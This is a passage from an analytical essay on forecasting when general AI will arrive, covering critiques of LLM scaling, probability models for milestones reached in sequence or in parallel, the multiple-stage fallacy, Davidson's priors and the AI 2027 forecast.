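Sutton disagrees with the many people who have cited his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a justification for scaling up LLMs. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that LLMs use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, which the essay warned against. He expects LLMs to run out of human data, and systems that learn from their own experience to outperform them.

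Sutton's deeper complaint is that an LLM trained on text learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An agent that acts and sees the result can find out that it was wrong. He says a model talking to a user gets no such correction and will not change if the user's reply is unexpected.

Patel answered that text could give a model a sensible starting point for reinforcement learning. A model trained on a lot of text gets some answers right, which reinforcement learning can then reward. Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that it always had been in practice. He speculated that this was because researchers get locked into that approach.

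So far, Patel's combination has worked better than Sutton's account would suggest. Developers have kept adding reinforcement learning to models that began with human text, and one such model, GPT-6 Astra, learned the rules of unfamiliar games that it had never seen explained in text. Kobayashi and colleagues' simulated robots also had to imitate experts before they could learn the harder tasks. Neither result rules out a better method that starts from nothing. But Sutton's best examples are games, which a program can easily practise millions of times. Patel's counterexample is the Arctic seal hunt, which takes a long series of steps that nobody could work out alone and that each generation learns by watching the last.

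Sutton objects to the choice of method. He still believes one general method could deliver all the missing breakthroughs, and his OaK design is an attempt at such a method.

### Errors that training barely notices

Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling will not make neural networks reliable. In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he wrote that deep learning works best when the stakes are low and rough results will do.

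Gwern's figures suggest why this might be so, although he draws a different conclusion from them. A model that guesses "he" or "she" at random makes obvious mistakes, but getting them all right would lower its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Later improvements lower it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Reliability does improve prediction, as the second premise requires, but by so little that training may never produce it.

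One reply is to reward whole tasks instead of single steps. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. The second model's accuracy per step is less than one percentage point higher, but if the reward comes only at the end, its average reward is almost two and a half times as high. This gives reinforcement learning a strong signal for removing the rare mistakes.

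This method works where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, the areas where models have improved most. It works less well for a legal opinion or a business plan, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years. In 2026, models still gave different answers when asked the same everyday question more than once. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest in fields where developers cannot score answers automatically.

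Clune, though an optimist, also takes seriously a problem with giving a reward only at the end, which is that a system that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. He borrows the example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, where every bacterium scores zero. A reward can also steer a system in the wrong direction. Nobody would have invented the microwave oven by paying engineers to heat food a little faster each year, because the invention came from work on radar. Clune proposes having an algorithm generate tasks that are just hard enough for the learner at each stage. He considered this the hardest and least studied part of his programme.

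### One reward or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a single number can't capture what an intelligent agent has to balance. A negotiator, for example, wants to persuade the other side and also to keep its trust. Suppose she can negotiate in three ways:

| Approach | Persuasion | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 0 |
| Friendly | 0 | 10 |
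| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weight *w* on persuasion and 1 − *w* on trust, the three approaches earn 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so no choice of weights will teach an agent the balanced approach, even if its owner wants it.

But this problem comes from adding the scores. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the three approaches earn 0, 0 and 4, so a single number can still favour the balanced one. Vamplew and colleagues give other examples that are harder to fix. An agent that has learned about persuasion and trust separately can change its behaviour at once when its owner's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the combined number has little information about how to adapt.

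They also concede that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, and even a basic form of language. They describe evolution as a process with one objective, reproduction, that gave animals many separate drives, such as hunger and thirst. That example supports the other side, since it shows that a process with one measure of success can build an agent with many goals.

### Learning from the physical world

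Yann LeCun disputes the third premise. At Davos in January 2026, he said that LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Models can pass the bar exam, but there are still no domestic robots, and LeCun does not expect training on text to produce them.

LeCun's reason, which he has given for years, is that text comes in separate units from a limited set, while what a camera records is continuous and has very many dimensions. An LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 units can give a probability to every possible next one. But there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, and no model can give each of them a probability in the same way. Most of the detail is also impossible to predict and not worth predicting, such as the exact movement of every leaf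 on a tree. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is trying to build models that learn from video but predict at a more abstract level, closer to objects and concepts.

Demis Hassabis has offered some evidence on the other side. He told Kantrowitz that Google's video generator, Veo, can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene, which he considers a step towards a model of the physical world, though not yet an accurate one. So a network can learn a lot from continuous data without listing every possible picture. But producing a scene that looks right is easier than predicting what will happen if a robot pulls the tablecloth. GPT-6 Astra's poor score on everyday questions about photographs and videos also suggests that LeCun has identified a real weakness.

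He has not shown that the abilities need separate solutions. If his own approach works, one learning method trained on enormous amounts of video will supply both planning and common sense about the physical world. One method would then be enough, as the single-method argument claims, but that method would not be LLMs and would count as a conceptual breakthrough.

The supply of data is a separate problem. One of Gwern's own reasons for doubt was that the subtler abilities might need more text than exists. Hassabis concedes there was "some truth" in worries about data running out, but says developers can still get more out of what they have. Developers can also train models on data that other models have generated. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton and Khurram Javed call such synthetic data "a big mistake". That view follows from their belief that the world is far more complex than any simulator.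 They may be right about household robots, but their objection seems weaker in mathematics, where a computer can check a generated proof.

### What more pre-training cannot change

If general AI must make lasting changes to its weights as it works, pre-training cannot meet that requirement at any scale, because it ends before the work begins. This is the clearest objection to the strong scaling hypothesis, and it doesn't require predicting how far the error will fall.

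Gwern's best reply is that training can teach a model to learn without changing its weights. GPT-3 learned this way from examples in its prompt. He cites the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, who found that a system with a memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, will learn how to learn whether or not anyone intends it. But what such a system learns lasts only as long as its memory does, so the dispute over context windows and notes applies here too.

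Clune's reply is better, because he would have training determine how the weights should change. In one of his group's methods, some units in the network control how fast other parts learn. They can switch learning on in the part that handles the present task and off everywhere else, which protects old skills. An outer round of training set these switches, instead of researchers setting them by hand, by rewarding networks that learned new tasks without forgetting old ones. This produced networks that could do so, and Clune reports that a later version learned 600 tasks in sequence. However, the tasks were simple compared with a job, and people had chosen to include the controlling units.

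The objection therefore refutes the claim that pre-training alone will be enough, but not the claim that learning will be enough. Someone still has to make such a method work in a model the size of an LLM.

Clune's programme also has a mixed record on designing networks automatically. By 2019, algorithms had designed better image-recognition networks than people had, and Clune expected automatic search to replace design by hand. But people designed the transformer, which most leading models still use.

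### What researchers believe

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

The result is good evidence that the single-method argument was a minority view among respondents, but weaker evidence that the argument is wrong. The survey came out before reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and "current approaches" could mean pre-training alone or everything a leading laboratory does. Someone who expects LLMs to need only one modest addition could have answered "unlikely".

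Hassabis holds roughly that position. He is sure that foundation models, large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses, will be a key component of AGI. He is unsure only whether they are "a key component or the only component", and he leans towards the first. He is also interested in hybrids such as AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a human-designed search procedure. In his view, even scaling up "involves innovation", so he and Gwern differ less than their slogans suggest. If Hassabis is right, one method could still solve most of the items on Russell's list while one or two items delayed the rest.

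### AI systems that look for the missing ideas

The milestones could also arrive together even when each needs its own breakthrough, if AI systems do the research. Suppose four unrelated problems would each take human researchers ten years. If automated research were ten times as fast, it would solve all four in about a year.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They suggest that anyone who assumes AGI is far off should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research or complete several-week software projects on their own.

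Anthropic's figures are the closest to a direct measurement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. The share was less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also said in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

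OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

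Both figures are the companies' own, and neither measures speed. If Claude's 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that share instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To go ten times as fast, Anthropic would have to automate 90% of the work, including the wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The amount of code written is an even less reliable guide to speed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

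In outside tests, AI agents have been better at carrying out research than at having good ideas. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same on one of the questions. Two cases can't establish a rate of failure, and the companies that made these models have since released stronger ones. But the agents fell short on ideas, which a conceptual breakthrough depends on.

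Relying on automated research may also be circular. To find the missing ideas, an AI has to decide which questions are worth asking, remember what failed last month and form new concepts, and those abilities are on the list of missing breakthroughs. If it needs them first, people will have to make at least some of the breakthroughs before automated research can help with the others.

It may not need them, though. Evolution worked without concepts or plans, and Hassabis's laboratory already combines LLMs with evolutionary methods in AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes many variations and keeps the ones that score best. A search like this could find a way to stop networks forgetting without a theory of why it works, if researchers can test each candidate quickly. Continual learning is hard to test quickly, because researchers need to know whether a model still has its old skills after months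 of new lessons. Discovering actions may be easier to test, since a simulated robot can try to stand up thousands of times in an afternoon.

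## How a list of milestones becomes a probability for a date

To turn a list of milestones into a probability for a date, a forecaster has to estimate how long each milestone will take and make an assumption about how the milestones depend on each other. A made-up example shows how much that assumption affects the probability.

Suppose three milestones remain, and researchers need an average of five years for each. Suppose also that a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment, however long people have been looking, so the chance is about 1 in 60 every month. The waiting time for each milestone then has an exponential distribution. This assumption is crude, because researchers learn from their failures, but it fits Russell's view that nobody can predict when a new idea will come, and it keeps the arithmetic simple.

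### One after another, in parallel or all at once

The chance of waiting ten years for one milestone without success is (59/60)¹²⁰, or about 13%, because ten years contain 120 months. With days or seconds in place of months, the answer settles at

P(no breakthrough in t years) = e^(−t/5)

where e is about 2.718. For ten years this is e⁻², or 0.1353.

**A shared solution.** If one advance solves all three problems, there is only one wait:

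P(finished within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/5)

The chance that the wait ends within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/5) = 1 − 0.1353, or 86%. The median is the time by which this chance reaches one half. Setting e^(−t/5) to ½ gives a median of 5 × ln 2, or 3.5 years. The median is shorter than the five-year average because a few very long waits pull the average up.

**In parallel.** Now suppose that three teams work at the same time and nothing one team finds helps or hinders the others. All three have to succeed, so their chances multiply:

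P(finished within t years) = (1 − e^(−t/5))³

The chance that all three teams succeed within ten years is 0.8647³, or 65%. The median is the time t at which this chance reaches ½, so each team's chance must then be the cube root of ½, or 0.794. That makes e^(−t/5) equal to 0.206, so t is 7.9 years.

Finally, suppose that nobody can start on a milestone until the previous one is finished. The easiest way to find the answer is to count breakthroughs. Let x = t/5, the average number of breakthroughs in t years if there were always another milestone to work on. Divide the t years into n short intervals, where n is very large. Each interval then has an x/n chance of containing a breakthrough.

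- The chance of no breakthroughs is (1 − x/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−x).
- A single breakthrough could fall in any of n intervals, so its chance is n × (x/n) times the chance that the rest are empty. This approaches x · e^(−x).
- Two breakthroughs could fall in any of n(n − 1)/2 pairs of intervals. Multiplying by (x/n)² and by the chance that the rest are empty gives a number that approaches (x²/2) · e^(−x).

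In all three cases the work is unfinished, so

P(finished within t years) = 1 − e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2)

For ten years, x is 2 and the result is 1 − 0.1353 × 5, or 32%. The median has no simple formula, but trying different values of x shows that the chance reaches 50% at x = 2.674, or 13.4 years.

### A milestone missing from the list

Russell allowed that there might be a few more breakthroughs after his four. If the example has a fourth, unlisted milestone that must be reached in sequence, the work is also unfinished after three breakthroughs, which adds x³/6 inside the brackets. The chance of finishing within ten years falls to 14%, and the median rises to 18.4 years.

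The table also gives the results for four milestones in the other two cases. The bottom row is based on the assumption that the shared advance also solves the unlisted problem.

| How the milestones depend on each other | Median, three milestones | Within ten years | Median, four milestones | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 13.4 years | 32% | 18.4 years | 14% |
| In parallel and independently | 7.9 years | 65% | 9.2 years | 56% |
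| One shared solution | 3.5 years | 86% | 3.5 years | 86% |

Adding a milestone to the sequence lowers the ten-year chance by 18 percentage points. Working on the same three milestones in parallel raises it by 32 points, and a shared solution raises it by 54. So two forecasters could agree on every milestone and its difficulty but still disagree about whether general AI is likely within ten years. A forecaster with a longer list could even be more optimistic, since four milestones in parallel are more likely to be finished in ten years than three in sequence.

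A forecaster who thinks a strict sequence and a shared solution equally likely should average the two probabilities, which gives 59%. That is also the ten-year chance for a sequence of only two milestones (1 − 0.1353 × 3), so giving even odds to a shared solution changes the probability as much as removing one milestone from the list.

The true figure would be either 32% or 86%, so the 59% average describes neither possibility well. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as point estimates. Here, keeping the two scenarios separate would be more informative than averaging them.

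The shared-solution case may also be too optimistic, because an idea that solves three problems could be much harder to find than one that solves only one. Suppose finding it takes 15 years on average, as long as the whole sequence. The chance of finding it within ten years is then 1 − e^(−10/15), or 49%, still well above the 32% for the sequence. A single search is more likely than a series of three to end very early, and also more likely to take decades.

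### If research speeds up

If AI systems doubled the speed of research from the start, ten years would produce as much progress as 20 years at the old speed. The chance of finishing within ten years would rise to 76% for the sequence, 95% for the parallel case and 98% for the shared solution. The assumption about dependence would then matter less, because the work would probably be finished in time in all three cases.

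The timing of the speed-up matters too. If research doubled in speed only after five years, ten calendar years would produce as much research as 15 years at the original speed, and the chance of completing the sequence within those ten years would be 58%. If the speed-up came only after the first two milestones, the chance could not exceed 59%, however large the speed-up, because the first two would take as long as before. A forecaster should expect the second case if automated research needs most of the missing abilities.

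But if each milestone doubles the speed of work on the next, the average waits are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. The sequence then has a 68% chance of finishing within ten years and a median of 7.5 years, slightly better than if three independent teams worked on the milestones in parallel at the old speed. More than half of the average delay comes from the first milestone, so a forecaster who expects such acceleration should worry most about how long that one will take.

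### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster can also start with a date and estimate the chance of meeting every condition by then. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. It splits the outcome into ten steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

They put the chance of having the necessary algorithms by 2043 at 60%, and of finding a way for such AI to learn faster than people at 40%. They gave 16% to running costs falling below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker, and 46% to a large enough expansion of chip and power production. Multiplied together, along with a step for cheap, good robots, these give about 1%. The remaining steps concern events that could derail progress, such as wars, pandemics and economic depressions, and lower the product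 to 0.4%.

Running costs lower the result the most. Without that step, it would be 2.5% instead of 0.4%. Missing ideas matter less, because most or all of Russell's list would fall under the algorithms step, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave better than even odds. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that researchers will make the conceptual breakthroughs in time.

Multiplying ten probabilities also makes the result very sensitive to small changes in them. If every step had a probability of 58%, the product would be about 0.4%. At 80% per step it would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. Few people could say from experience whether an unprecedented event is 80% or 90% likely, but choosing 90% over 80% for every step more than triples the result.

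### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks people should not use this method. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the website Arbital, explains the objection using an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

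Arbital accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver more likely went wrong in estimating the later stages. A candidate who has already survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%. Even people who know this find it hard to raise their estimates enough when they are only imagining the earlier successes.

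Suppose AI requires ten steps and is equally likely to be an easy problem, in which each step has a 95% chance of success, or a hard one, in which each has a 65% chance. A forecaster asked about a single step in isolation should answer 80%, and multiplying ten such answers gives 11%. But the chance of passing all ten is the average of 0.95¹⁰ and 0.65¹⁰, which is 31%. Multiplying the 80% answers gives too low a figure because it ignores that each success makes the problem more likely to be easy, which raises the chance of passing the next step. After nine successes, the chance of passing the tenth is 94%.

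The other main problem, according to Arbital, is that people forget alternative routes. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology".

### The reply, and what it leaves unanswered

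Multiplying the probabilities is correct, because the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the fallacy and said they had allowed for it. In the discussion of their essay, they agreed that AI progress, running costs and the scale of manufacturing are "massively correlated". They said they had already taken this into account in their 46% for chips and power, and would have given a much lower figure if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps succeeded.

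That answers the complaint about conditioning, if they adjusted by enough, but not the complaint about alternative routes, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pressed in the same discussion. He called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to go right together. If five independent random quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32. But their sum is above its own average half the time, because a large surplus in one can make up for shortfalls in others.

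Christiano thought several of the ten steps could compensate for each other in this way. Very capable AI could do physical work with today's robots, while weaker AI would need far better ones, so asking about robots separately makes little sense. He withdrew part of his criticism after noticing that the essay did consider algorithms much more efficient than the brain, but he still objected to the overall method.

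Sanders replied that the comparison misdescribed their view, because they had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that conditioning does not help if the steps are not required. He gave the example of a war, which might delay AGI without preventing it by 2043, so AGI by that date does not require avoiding war. Sanders said that their 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. Christiano then argued that this made war one of many factors that could delay AGI, and that a fair list would also include factors that could speed it up.

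Another commenter pointed out to Sanders that if the five technical and industrial steps are so hard, they will probably be finished only just before 2043, leaving little time for anything to derail progress afterwards. Sanders told Christiano nearly the opposite, that when success comes so close to the deadline, even a short delay would mean missing it. Which argument is right depends on whether the estimates for the first five steps already allow for wars and depressions. If they do, counting the same disasters again makes the overall probability too low.

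Sanders suggested that the real disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, then better algorithms, lower costs and better robots would tend to arrive together, and the later probabilities should be close to 100%. If it doesn't, it is more reasonable to multiply the probabilities of overcoming ten fairly separate obstacles. Their dispute is therefore partly about what distinguishes the rows of the table above.

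Listing alternative routes can also mislead, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten need continual learning and nobody achieves it, all ten fail. People underestimate how much the items on a list have in common, so a long list of routes makes success look too likely, just as a long list of obstacles makes it look too unlikely.

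### Davidson's treatment of several hard problems

In the five-year example, the forecaster learns nothing from a decade of failure, because the average wait is fixed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, assumed instead that nobody knows how hard AGI is and that each year without it is evidence that it is hard. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

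Davidson treats each year since 1956, when the field began, as a trial that could have produced AGI. His central assumption is that the first year had a 1 in 300 chance. After n failed years, the chance for the next one is

1 / (300 + n)

By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the next year's chance was 1 in 364 (300 + 64). The chance of failing for 16 more years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, or about 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Replacing 300 with 2 gives an older rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and raises the chance to 20%. Davidson rejects that version for AGI because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year.

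Davidson then asks what happens if AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. He chooses the first-year chances so that the probability of AGI within the first 100 years stays the same. With two achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with 100 it is 6.9%. The chance rises because needing many achievements makes success in the early years very unlikely, so more of the fixed 100-year total has to fall later. The effect is stronger when he requires the achievements to come in order.

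These figures assume that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, but not how many. Using a list such as Russell's adds the assumption that several particular problems remain. Davidson shows how much difference this makes in an appendix, where he applies Laplace's rule to each problem, counts 64 years of failure on every one, and multiplies the results.

| Independent problems unsolved in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
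|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all are solved by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance that all are solved by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

In the earlier example, three problems worked on in parallel had a 65% chance of being solved within ten years. Here the chance is less than 1% within 16 years, mainly because 64 years of failure are taken as evidence that each problem is very hard, whereas the example assumed an average wait of five years for each.

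Davidson does not endorse the low numbers. He calls the assumption of independence "aggressive" and points out that the numbers would be the same if AGI had originally required 1,000 achievements and researchers had already managed 997. Most people would take that record as a sign that the last three would be achieved too, but under independence it provides no evidence about them.

It may also be wrong to count failures from 1956, since nobody could work seriously on some of the problems until others were solved. Davidson mentions counting only about five years of attempts but doesn't calculate the result. By the same rule, each problem would then have a 73% chance of being solved within 16 years, and all three would have a 38% chance, almost 50 times the figure in the table. Continual learning could be counted either way. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than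 35 years, but they have had LLMs to experiment on for less than a decade.

Another way to represent research speeding up is to measure effort in something other than years. If each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research counts as a trial, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because the number of researchers has grown quickly. If trials depend on the computing power used to develop AI, it rises to 15%. Davidson weighed these versions together, allowed a small chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He meant this as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at what AI systems could do.

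Davidson also argues that forecasters who split their confidence between several models must adjust the split as years pass without AGI. In the half-and-half mix above, the chance of reaching the tenth year without AGI is 13.5% if the milestones share a solution and 67.7% if they must be reached in a strict sequence. The second figure is five times the first, so a forecaster who started with even odds should by then give the shared solution only a 1 in 6 chance.

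If one of the three milestones arrived alone, that would be stronger evidence against a shared solution, which would have brought the other two with it. Something like this has already happened with Russell's list. Language models now answer everyday questions about as well as people do, but their weights are still fixed after release. One advance can therefore no longer deliver all four of his milestones at once, though one could still deliver those that remain.

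## Forecasts that rest on lists of milestones

Russell usually refuses to predict when superintelligent AI will arrive, and in *Human Compatible* (pp. 76–77) he gives three reasons. The first is that earlier predictions were wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The second is that there will be no clear moment of arrival, because machines will overtake people in one area after another. The third is that nobody can schedule a conceptual breakthrough.

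At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, he did guess that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime, barring catastrophes. In the book he puts his estimate at about eighty years. He calls this considerably more conservative than the view of the typical AI researcher, who expected human-level AI around the middle of the century.

Russell's list is his reason for not expecting AI suddenly, though he doesn't calculate the eighty years from it. He writes that if AI needed only one new idea, as Szilard's chain reaction did, people would probably be unprepared and would soon lose control of it (p. 78). He expects "breathing space" because AI needs several, but he still thinks it prudent to prepare for quick progress and believes the discovery of actions could come at any moment (p. 90).

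These views are consistent if the ideas have to come separately. Suppose the four breakthroughs must come one after another and each is as likely in one year as in the next. A median of eighty years then means an average wait of about 22 years for each, though any of them could still come tomorrow. If one idea supplied all four, a single insight could be enough, as it was for Szilard, and the breathing space would disappear.

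As a rough check on Russell's estimate of eighty years, the same assumptions imply a 27% chance of at least one breakthrough in the seven years after the book came out, and a 4% chance of at least two. If language and common sense is the only breakthrough so far, there is therefore little reason to reject his estimate. But if what reasoning models can do means that managing mental activity has arrived too, there is good reason to think eighty years is too long.

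Russell also made a forecast about robots that pick up varied objects, which aren't on his list. He thought researchers would probably solve the core problems within a decade (p. 74). That decade has about three years left, and in January 2026 Hassabis still thought robotics was far from the physical intelligence he wanted.

### Counting past insights

The Median Group, a small research group, tried to base a forecast on a count of past discoveries. It listed major insights in the history of AI and used them to build an interactive model, first published in 2018. A forum post, *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, quotes the group's main assumption that AI advances by accumulating insights that improve what machines can do without using more resources. The group deliberately left out the effect of more computing power.

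Epoch AI explains the method in a review of forecasting models. A discovery counts if it is at least as significant as long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1990s network design that could carry information across a long sequence. The group fitted a straight line to the number of such discoveries since 1945. The user guesses what share of the necessary discoveries people have already made, and the model extends the line until it reaches 100%.

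The slope of the line comes from history, but the date depends on the user's guess at what share of the insights had been found by 2018. Suppose the count started near zero in 1945, so that the insights known in 2018 took 73 years to find. If they were 80% of the total, the rest would take another 18 years, until 2036. If they were half, the rest would take until 2091, and if they were a fifth, until 2310.

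A user who doesn't want to guess can choose a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that AI needs vastly more insights than people have found. In its simplest form, the chance that *k* times the present number will be enough is

P(k) = 1 − k^(−α)

where a smaller α makes very large totals more likely. Epoch AI gives the model's results as a 4% chance of general or transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. An α of about 0.22 roughly reproduces these figures. On the straight line, the number of insights in 2100 would be slightly more than twice the number in 2018, so the model gives only about a 15% chance that doubling the insights of 2018 would be enough.

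The model assumes that every insight takes the same time to find. Epoch AI points out that later insights could take longer if researchers found the easy ones first, or less time if the field gains money and researchers. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3%.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that the discovery of software vulnerabilities and of new mathematics has clearly sped up, but that public records of improvements to algorithms show no appreciable acceleration yet, even in two series to which LLMs contributed. This is puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial expense. The public records also track much smaller improvements than the invention of LSTM, so they offer only weak support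 for a straight-line forecast.

Leaving out computing power is a more serious weakness. In 2018 researchers already had the transformer and knew how to pre-train a network on text. Much of the later progress in language and common sense came from using these ideas on a far larger scale. A forecaster who counted only new insights would have underestimated that progress.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, listed abilities that AI still lacked and estimated how long each would take. Their forecast accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. They predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, rather than AGI itself. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. They expected it to speed up the rest of AI research.

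Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with an AI that matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people can make significant progress in eight hours. It then lists the gaps that would remain between this AI and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones and adds a further difficulty, so the AI has to cross the gaps in order and the forecasters can add up the times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates for the same gaps. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

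| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a long time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
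| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide. Adding medians gives too low a total, because a gap is more likely to take far longer than its median than to take far less time. Lifland's 80% range for the first gap, for example, runs from 2 to 144 months. But the forecasters also expected AI to speed up research in the meantime, which shortens the total. With both effects included, the median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

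*Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which presents FutureSearch's view, confirms that its forecasters agreed with the list of steps, but their total time estimate is more than twice Jurkovic's. More than half of the difference comes from handling complex codebases and working without supplied feedback, which FutureSearch expected to take 29 months and Jurkovic expected to take six.

Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for connections between the gaps in two ways. They made a gap small if an AI that had crossed the earlier ones would already have most of the skill needed. For example, they expected the gap for handling several projects to take little more than a month to cross. They also assumed that if one gap turned out to be hard, the others probably would too.

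That second assumption makes the forecast less certain but doesn't bring the average date forward. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 6 or 18 months to close. If they are independent, there is a 25% chance that they take one year in total and a 25% chance that they take three. If they are always equally hard, each chance rises to 50%, but the average is still two years. A shared solution would bring the average date forward, because one advance would close both gaps.

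A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the row for unlisted gaps, arguing that people are bad at judging what a task requires and so discover more gaps once AI has crossed the original ones. Someone replied that with earlier benchmarks it had usually been clearer that a high score would be nowhere near enough, but conceded that some people had once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Lifland had allowed five and a half months for the unlisted gaps, less than he allowed for lower cost and higher speed.

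### How the AI 2027 dates changed

Other critics examined the calculations, and Lifland agreed to change some of them. One problem concerns the time horizon, a measure by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland used the growth of time horizons to estimate the first gap and to make a simpler forecast with no list of gaps. In the simpler forecast, he gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months.

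If the doublings keep getting shorter in this way, infinitely many of them fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. By the end of 2028, an AI would be able to do tasks of any length, even if nothing else sped up research. The forecast date therefore hardly depends on how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, AI would reach one month of work after 28 months and 1,200 years of work after 41, a difference of 13 months. With doublings of a constant 4.5 months, the difference would be 62 months.

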